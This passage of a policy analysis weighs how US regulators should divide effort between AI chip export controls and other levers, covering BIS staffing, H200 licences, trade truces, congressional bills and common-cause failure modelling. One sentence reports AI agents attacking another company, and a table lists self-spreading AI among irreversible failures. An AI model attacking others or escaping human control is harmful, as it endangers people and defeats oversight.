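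The budgets aren't fully separate, however. The House bill nearly doubles BIS's funding but cuts the Commerce Department's total by almost $1 billion, or 8.8%. The International Trade Administration, whose 2,278 employees Dorsey compared with BIS's 585, would lose a quarter of its money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, is also part of the Commerce Department, so it competes for money in the same bill. Europe and California pay for their own enforcement, so a larger BIS doesn't reduce their budgets.

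Neither side can say how many officers chip controls need, because BIS hasn't worked it out. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, before any AI chip rules existed. BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next budget request. The Commerce Department has agreed to make such a plan. Until it does, the best guide to staffing is to prioritise work that no other body can do. On present evidence, that means licence officers and record analysts for the November rule, and more people in South-East Asia. Model examiners would be more useful in an agency with authority over developers, once Congress creates one.

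## Whether chip controls use up political capital or save it

Only Congress can create a federal agency with authority over developers, and lawmakers will tolerate only so much opposition from companies, foreign governments and their own party. That tolerance is their political capital. People who want to concentrate on chips argue that doing so saves it. Congress has already passed the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS can write new chip rules without another vote, and both parties want to keep the best American chips from China's military. Every other lever needs its own law, and its own coalition to pass that law over opposition from the companies it would regulate.

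The opposing argument starts from the same facts. If most of the policy sits in one agency's rules, a rich industry can focus its lobbying on that agency, Beijing knows what to ask for in trade talks, and a president who wants a deal can give up the rules without a vote. A president could not trade away a Californian or European law so easily.

### A rule that nobody enforced

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office and gave exporters 120 days to comply, nearly all of them under President Trump. In May 2025 Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Congress did not vote on either decision. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and acknowledged that nobody had ever enforced it.

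BIS had nothing ready to replace it, which the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* compares to throwing out a toaster before buying another. For eighteen months, as most lawyers read the rules, Chinese companies could keep renting chips abroad that they couldn't buy.

The November rule, which replaced the Diffusion Rule, is stricter in one respect. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than 24 million aggregate TPP, or over 1,500 H100s, as a low-volume order without a licence. The November rule requires a licence once barred companies get the use of about half that. The two limits work differently, but a control that one administration drops can evidently come back in another form. No later rule can recover the year and a half of rented computing power lost in this case.

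Export rules are exempt from public notice and comment, which makes this pattern likely. BIS can issue a chip rule quickly and with little political effort, and the next officials can remove it just as quickly.

### Selling chips and taking a share

The government also reversed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China, but in exchange for a share of the revenue. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. For the H200, the share rose to 25%. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, explain that the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, so the government can collect its share as a tariff.

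On chips worth $1 billion, that tariff would bring in $250 million, more than BIS's budget for fiscal 2026. That revenue gives officials a reason unrelated to security for approving sales.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If most were H200s, which have the same processor as the H100, the licences covered more computing power than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. Hiring more officers to work on diversion could not make up for licences on that scale.

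None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. American policy isn't the only reason. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved imports selectively, sometimes only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and warned companies against foreign chips they didn't strictly need. Some H200s may have arrived anyway. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* mentions a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties, which is on a US export blacklist, bought some in October.

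The same article describes how the Commerce Department set the conditions for these sales. According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, Commerce sent its proposed conditions to Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for edits, and Teter then explained the companies' position to US agencies on a call that Kessler had asked him to join. Regulators often consult the firms they regulate, and it isn't clear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits. But the companies that the conditions were meant to restrain had a way to influence the drafting, and few lawmakers knew this at the time.

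### What Beijing can offer in return

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025, would extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Their stakes are combined, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another would fall under the rule. The rule would change little for advanced AI chips, because exporters already need a licence for any customer with a Chinese parent. It would matter more for factory equipment, components and other goods that an unlisted subsidiary could buy for its listed owner.

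On 9 October 2025, Beijing expanded its own export licensing of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Within weeks, the two governments reached a truce. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The US suspension was to last one year, until 9 November 2026.

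BIS extended its one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule by two months. This matched the truce between the United States and China, which the two governments had agreed in September to extend to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and set aside the public comments it had received on the rule. On the same day, China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The Affiliates Rule still exists, but when it takes effect now depends on trade negotiators.

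It is less certain how much of this retaliation chip controls caused. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that American technology controls provoked Beijing's rare-earth licensing, which began with seven elements on 4 April 2025. He expects Washington to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to replace part of the supply, and notes that American missile guidance systems use rare-earth magnets. Triolo is a partner at a firm that advises companies on China, and he does not mention that the April licensing began two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on nearly every country, which could also explain it. The October expansion fits his argument better, since it came nine days after the Affiliates Rule appeared in the Federal Register.

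New Entity List additions also became rare after the truce. By Senator Warren's count, BIS added nobody between October 2025 and July 2026. The timing suggests that BIS held back for the sake of the talks, though a government shutdown and staff losses could explain some of it. Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it in November were all in South-East Asia, so listing them was less likely to anger Beijing than listing a Chinese national champion. The Pentagon felt similar pressure. Triolo writes that in February it took down an updated list of Chinese military companies after the White House intervened, although Alibaba and Tencent are on the list now.

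Denying China chips gives Beijing a reason to retaliate, whichever agency is responsible, but a law requiring American developers to report accidents does not. The risk of retaliation comes from the aim of denial, so spreading effort to other levers avoids it only if they serve a different aim. The truce can also be read more favourably. If a government someday wanted China to accept limits on AI, access to chips would be one of the few things it could offer, and it could make that offer only if the controls could be lifted.

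### Who wrote the November rule

BIS said the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual, because the Commerce Department holds the legal authority and BIS normally drafts its own rules. WilmerHale's lawyers saw a disagreement behind this wording, and press accounts report one too. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes a split cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is reportedly the main critic of how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick enforces the controls, but the White House publicly sides with Lutnick.

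The rule came out during a scandal. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies this, and Huang says he never believed she was a spy. Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors.

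BIS released the rule on 16 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the affair. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials had probably drafted much of it before the first reports appeared. If so, the scandal had more effect on which side won the argument inside the government than on the content of the policy.

This episode supports both sides. Because the rule relied on an existing statute, two other parts of the executive branch could push it through within weeks and without Congress, even though BIS's leadership may not have wanted it. But Bessent has also led trade talks with Beijing, so his department, which helped write the rule, could offer it as a concession in the next round.

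### The industry's side

Supporters of using several levers expect the chip industry to resist, and it has. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia was among the strongest opponents in Washington of curbs on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The clearest sign of influence came in 2025, when Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and the act was dropped from that year's final defence bill. Weeks later the administration cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China. The Business Times also reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has drawn attention to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, made months before the H200 decision.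 The order of events doesn't prove that the meeting or the gift affected either outcome.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also objects on the merits, calling the proposed security features for chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Its author, a former congressman, voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US rules. He thinks chip controls will have the same result, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

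The satellite case is a fair warning about how customers behave, but advanced chips are harder to replace than satellites. Foreign firms could build a satellite without American components, while a foreign rival to Nvidia still needs advanced factories and lithography machines that the United States and its allies control. Huawei's chips also remain much weaker than Nvidia's, so counting its accelerators exaggerates its progress.

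Chip controls also involve more than one political fight. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling or servicing most advanced chipmaking tools for China, and would give them eight months to comply. It wouldn't directly limit Nvidia's sales, but China accounted for 19% of the Dutch toolmaker ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The act could also tighten supplies of ordinary chips for cars and consumer electronics, according to the article, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. A government that extends its chip controls to remote access and chipmaking tools therefore takes on cloud companies, toolmakers, carmakers and allied governments.

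### The chip bills after the elections

The bills that would write these controls into law had stalled for more than a year before the scandal. Lawmakers now want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version of the act the full House passed with the one the Senate Armed Services Committee approved. Negotiators still have to agree on a final text.

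| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress block advanced chip sales to China; the latest draft bans the most advanced outright | In the Senate's defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking and reports of suspected diversion | In the Senate's defence bill |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop supplying and servicing Chinese chip factories | In the Senate's defence bill |
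| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing power | Passed the House 369 to 22 in January; not law |
| GAIN AI Act | Put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |

Part of the GAIN AI Act's purpose survives in the H200 licence terms, which require exporters to certify that sales to China won't materially delay American orders. But BIS can change those terms whenever it likes, which it couldn't do with a statute.

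The prospects for the other bills improved quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding chip restrictions to the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The White House has added its own language on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act without endorsing the bills. Nvidia has also softened its position. It signalled openness to government limits and will make some foreign cloud providers use its location-tracking software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia had less to lose by then, because its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero.

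In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. He wants them to pass, so his figure is more an informed hope than a forecast. He also expects policy concessions in return. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says the reason to attach the measures to defence funding is that President Trump wants the money and would have to sign almost anything that came with it.

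If the measures fail, sponsors must start again in January, when Democrats take over with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Democrats could then pass a chip bill in the House without Republican votes, but would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

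A statute would address the weakness that the Diffusion Rule and the H200 sales exposed, because a president couldn't repeal it in a trade deal, though BIS would still decide how hard to enforce it. The case for using the next congressional vote on chips is therefore stronger than the case for assigning the next enforcement officer to them. Officers enforce whatever rules exist, and for two years the biggest changes have come from rewriting those rules.

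### What the alternatives cost

In California and New York, governors signed laws on AI developers only after sponsors accepted weaker duties. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, after much of the AI industry and several of the state's Democrats in Congress had opposed it. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor didn't sign it until December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

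A rich industry also opposes these laws. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, and it chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York bill, as its first target. Some in Washington have tried to override state laws altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote suggests that states can defend their powers across party lines, though the idea of overriding state laws has returned since.

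The federal route is harder. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add incident reporting, audits and disclosure, and to override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. The chip bills have sponsors from both parties, including Warren and the Republican Jim Banks on the AI Overwatch Act. By this measure, chip controls take less political capital in Congress.

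September's White House accord on internal controls used the least political capital of any measure. It needed no vote and met no organised resistance, because it is voluntary and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. By contrast, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, AI liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, all of which companies would have good reason to fight.

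### Whether one fight drains support for another

A fight over chips could use up support for other AI laws. Lawmakers who trade concessions to keep chip provisions in the defence bill have fewer to offer later, and hearings on chips leave committees fewer days for other AI bills. Committee chairs also compete over jurisdiction. Semafor reported in November that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI to protect theirs.

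Working on chip controls could also build support for other AI regulation. Members of Congress who learn about AI through chips may go on to regulate developers, and a win gives a coalition staff, allies and confidence. The two causes advanced together in November 2026. As the chip bills gathered endorsements, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Democrats planned investigations of chip exports and AI companies' safety disclosures.

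But these events had causes of their own. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and the Nvidia scandal gave the chip bills a push that no campaign had planned. The events therefore don't show whether the chip fight helped the developer bills, hurt them or made no difference. The state laws are weak evidence too, because although California and New York passed them while Washington argued about chips, mostly different people worked on them.

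Roll-call votes in the new Congress may help a little. If members who back chip limits also back the FRONTIER Act, the chip fight at least hasn't exhausted them, though they might simply worry about AI in general. For now, the claim that concentrating on chips saves political capital for later is a guess, and so is the claim that several fights would build more of it. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that chip rules have taken little political effort to make and that presidents have lost little political support by giving them up.

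## Whether relying on chips creates a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system. Presidents have found chip rules easy to give up, which is a bigger problem if those rules are a government's main lever. Assigning all 100 new officers to chips risks having the chip controls disabled while every other lever is still weak.

### What could disable the chip controls

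A president's change of mind is the quickest way for chip controls to fail. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop enforcing a chip rule in a day without Congress's agreement, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. But even that reversal left the 2022 and 2023 controls in force, and the decision to sell H200s to China did not change the limits on chipmaking tools.

The effect of a stalled agency would depend on which staff stop work. If licensing officers stop, as they did for months in early 2025, exporters can't get permission and legal sales stop, so the controls become stricter by accident. If enforcement agents stop, smuggling becomes easier. A long stall would also anger buyers in allied countries and give the industry a good argument for repeal.

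A court could decide that BIS has exceeded its authority, most likely over rented computing power. A broad ruling could also undo orders like the one against Anthropic. Even then, BIS could still control chips and machines that cross a border.

China's own chip industry would weaken the controls gradually. Huawei still makes far too few chips to replace American ones, and if that changed, officials would at least have warning and could move officers to other work.

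Since October 2022, none of these events has removed all the controls at once. But four years without a total collapse is only weak evidence that one is unlikely, because even with a 20% chance of collapse each year, the controls would survive four years about 41% of the time.

### Taiwan

Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of the chip supply chain as a strength, and Barnett calls it a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. Companies that depend on the chips see it as a danger. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, before a planned share sale, that most of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC. A war, a blockade, a natural disaster or a loss of electricity or water there could severely disrupt supply. Anthropic added that factories elsewhere might not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future,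 according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*.

Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this risk is easy to check. TSMC also has no spare capacity. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that customers wanted more chips than it could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

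A disaster in Taiwan would leave BIS with far fewer new chips to withhold, though export rules would stay in force. American companies and smugglers would both stop getting new chips. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the American lead would survive at first, but it would shrink as those chips wore out if the disruption lasted for years. Factories in China would also keep working, and Huawei's share of the world's new chips would jump.

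If the chip supply failed, the cause would matter as much as the loss of chips. After an earthquake, governments could still negotiate, and they would have fewer new chips to track. Barnett argues that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI impossible and push both countries to develop more powerful systems for military use. A war over Taiwan could therefore end both the supply of chips and the prospect of a treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* urges Washington to use US dependence on the island to make a business case for stability there, both at home and in Beijing.

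Regulators need the chip industry to consist of few firms, but those firms can have factories in different places. TSMC is investing $265 billion in American chipmaking, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. A TSMC factory in Arizona spreads the physical risk without adding a company for officials to watch. It also meets Barnett's minimum condition that chipmaking tools should go only to places likely to accept inspections later. The trade-off is therefore less severe than it first seems, but it will last for years because factories take a long time to build.

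Share prices are a poor guide to how likely a disaster is. Foreign investors held about 68% of TMSC in early December, the lowest share since 2005, and one fund manager cited export curbs and a possible blockade as concerns. But many funds also limit how much of one company they may own, and local buyers had helped push the shares up about 50% over the year, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026).

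### Why a back-up can fail too

A second lever helps in these situations only if whatever disables the chip controls doesn't disable it too. Nuclear engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, because reactors rely on backup pumps, valves and generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* explains that several components fail together when they share a cause and something connects them to it, such as the same design, maintenance staff, procedures or surroundings.

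Suppose a valve fails because workers following poor procedures set its switch incorrectly. The plant's owner checks the back-up valve and finds its switch set correctly. The Commission still counts the back-up as having been at risk, because the same poor procedures could have caused a different fault in it, such as badly fitted packing. Plant operators often dispute this approach, and the Commission accepts that it can overstate or understate the risk.

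In American reactors, about 2% of failures in a pair of matching components disable both, according to *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), which uses data from 1997 to 2015. The figure for 1991 to 2005 was about 4%. Even at 2%, if at least one of two pumps fails once in 1,000 uses, the plant loses both about once in 50,000 uses. If the pumps failed independently, it would lose both only about once in 4 million uses.

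Nobody has records like these for AI policy, and policy levers probably share more causes of failure than pumps do. BIS's smuggling investigators and a new team of model examiners would do different jobs, but a budget cut or a new Under Secretary could weaken both. Either might leave the investigators without overseas posts and the examiners without computers, and someone who looked only at those shortages would miss their common cause.

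Researchers have started asking the same question about methods for making AI systems behave as intended. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that if ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together, no better than with one safeguard. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three cheapest methods share almost all their weaknesses, largely because developers apply them in the same standard training process.

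Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it concerns training methods, not laws, but governments face a similar temptation. The easiest levers for the US government to add are those that BIS can create under existing export law, and these are also the most likely to fail along with chip controls. Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if its weaknesses are different. Whether that advice suits a government depends on how much less reliable the other lever is.

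### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation with assumed numbers can show when it pays to spread effort. Imagine 100 attempts to do something a government wants to prevent. A lever with a share b of the budget lets through a fraction e^(−kb) of them, where k measures how effective the lever is. There is also a probability q that the lever collapses and lets everything through. On average, the fraction that gets through is

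leak = q + (1 − q) × e^(−kb)

If k = 2 and q = 0.2, spending the whole budget on chip controls lets through about 14 of the 100 attempts when the controls work and all 100 when they collapse. The average is 100 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135), or about 31 attempts.

If the budget is instead split equally between chips and another equally effective lever, and an attempt has to get past both, each lever lets through 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.368, or 49%, of what reaches it. If the levers collapse independently, about 24 of the 100 attempts get past both. If they always collapse together, 31 do, and splitting the budget has gained nothing.

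The result also depends on how effective the other lever is. Suppose it is half as effective as chips (k = 1) but still collapses independently. An even split then lets through 34 attempts, compared with 30.8 if the whole budget goes to chips. The best split gives chips about 90% of the budget and lets through 30.7. In this example, the weaker lever adds almost nothing, and an equally effective lever that always fails with chips adds nothing. An even split with the weaker lever beats concentration only if each lever's chance of collapse is above about 35%.

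If neither lever can collapse (q = 0), spreading the budget across both never blocks more attempts than concentrating it on the more effective one. If the two are equally effective, 14 attempts get through however the government divides the budget. If the second is half as effective, 22 get through under an even split.

All of this assumes that chip controls could in principle stop every attempt, but some dangers don't depend on getting more chips. Someone may misuse a model downloaded from the internet, or a developer may test a model carelessly at home. If 30 of the 100 attempts avoid chip controls, spending everything on chips lets through about 52. If the other lever can stop any kind of attempt, but only half as effectively as chips stop the 70 they can reach, splitting the spending evenly between the two lets through 44.

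| Assumptions | All on chips | Even split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers never collapse; equally effective | 14% | 14% | Any |
| Equally effective; collapse independently | 31% | 24% | Even |
| Equally effective; half of one lever's collapses also disable the other | 31% | 27% | Even |
| Equally effective; always collapse together | 31% | 31% | Any |
| Other lever half as effective; collapse independently | 31% | 34% | About 90% on chips, leaking 31% |
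| Other lever half as effective; 30% of attempts avoid chips; collapse independently | 52% | 44% | Roughly even |
| Other lever half as effective; 30% of attempts avoid chips; always collapse together | 52% | 47% | About 40% on chips, leaking 47% |

Spreading effort can therefore be worthwhile even if the levers always fail together, as long as the other lever covers dangers that chips can't. But that lever has to be broad. If it could stop only the 30 attempts that avoid chips, the best split would put about 85% of the budget on chips and let through 51 attempts, hardly fewer than if the whole budget went to chips.

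These numbers come from assumptions, not evidence, and the calculation leaves out a lot:

- It treats all attempts as equally harmful. A single leaked model that helps people make biological weapons could do far more damage than thousands of smuggled chips.
- It assumes that even a small budget achieves something. In practice a team of five examiners may achieve nothing, which favours concentration.
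- It keeps the chance of collapse fixed. Lobbyists might attack a single prominent lever harder, or years of steady funding might make it more secure.
- It treats every collapse as total and ignores how long it lasts. Most of the failures described above would be partial, and some would be temporary.
- It assumes a single budget, although Brussels and Sacramento spend their own money.

### Which levers would fail along with chips

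BIS's chip controls depend on one agency, one main statute and one president. The table compares the other levers on these points.

| Lever | Who runs it | What it shares with BIS's chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for rented computing power | BIS | Agency, statute and president |
| Export orders on AI models | Commerce Department | Agency, statute and president |
| Limits on US investment in Chinese AI | Treasury | President |
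| Chip limits in the defence bill, if they pass | BIS, under a new law | Agency; a president couldn't repeal them alone |
| State laws on developers | California, New York and others | None of these, though Congress could override them |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | None of these |
| Controls on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools | Their own governments | None formally, but Washington presses for them |
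| Taiwan's planned controls on AI chips | Taiwan's government | None formally, but they would follow American rules |

The Diffusion Rule shows how putting several controls under one agency can matter. When BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, it dropped a control on model weights along with the chip licences.

California's law and the EU AI Act are much more independent, but neither can hold back a developer in China. The useful back-ups for that are in allied countries. Taiwan plans to make unauthorised shipments of AI chips and servers to China a crime under its Foreign Trade Act, Asianet Newsable reports, though Taiwan's economy minister gave no date. Taiwanese prosecutors could then pursue smugglers regardless of what BIS did. But the plan aims to bring Taiwan's rules closer to American ones, and if Washington stopped restricting a chip, Taiwan would have little reason to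 keep blocking its sale.

If the head of BIS moved 60 of the 100 officers from chips to AI models, the agency would cover more kinds of danger but gain little protection against a collapse, because the same president could redirect all 100. Congress could provide that protection by paying for examiners in an agency with its own statute, or by writing chip limits into law.

### Failures that can't be undone

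How much a collapse matters also depends on whether governments can recover from it. Barnett lists 15 developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less computing power; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can run and spread without people |
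| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Cheating on hardware monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence |

Most failures of the chip lever itself are in the two lower rows. A later government can replace a bad rule or negotiate inspections again, and officials might recover some of the chips they had lost track of. Barnett warns in the text, however, that chips could spread so widely that the problem became effectively irreversible, which is a gloomier view than the table gives. The upper row covers what someone might do while the controls were down. A company that discovered a method while nobody was enforcing the old chip rule would still know it after a new rule took effect.

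Barnett also marks 47 links between these developments, where one could cause another or make it worse. Training a catastrophically dangerous model has the most links leading into it, since eight of the other 14 developments could directly cause it and a ninth could make its effects worse. Refusing inspections is second, with eight developments that could cause or worsen it. That refusal would in turn worsen all three hardware problems and could make limits on research fail, so it could undermine both main parts of Barnett's plan, chip controls and research limits. Barnett assigned the links by judgement and gives no probabilities, so the number of links doesn't show how likely each event is.

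In this plan, a long-lasting restraint needs both chip controls and research limits, so the research limits aren't a back-up if chip controls fail. If each had an independent 20% chance of failing, both would hold only 64% of the time. Needing the research limits gives the plan another way to fail, even though it can't succeed without them.

Some researchers who want to keep the option of halting AI development have started looking for back-ups to chip controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses which levers would remain if controlling compute and securing AI companies weren't enough. Two of its suggestions, discouraging work on better algorithms and on distributed training, would only help keep compute controls effective. Another, steering leading experts towards safer work, could still slow development after chip controls had failed, though researchers are harder to track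 than chips.
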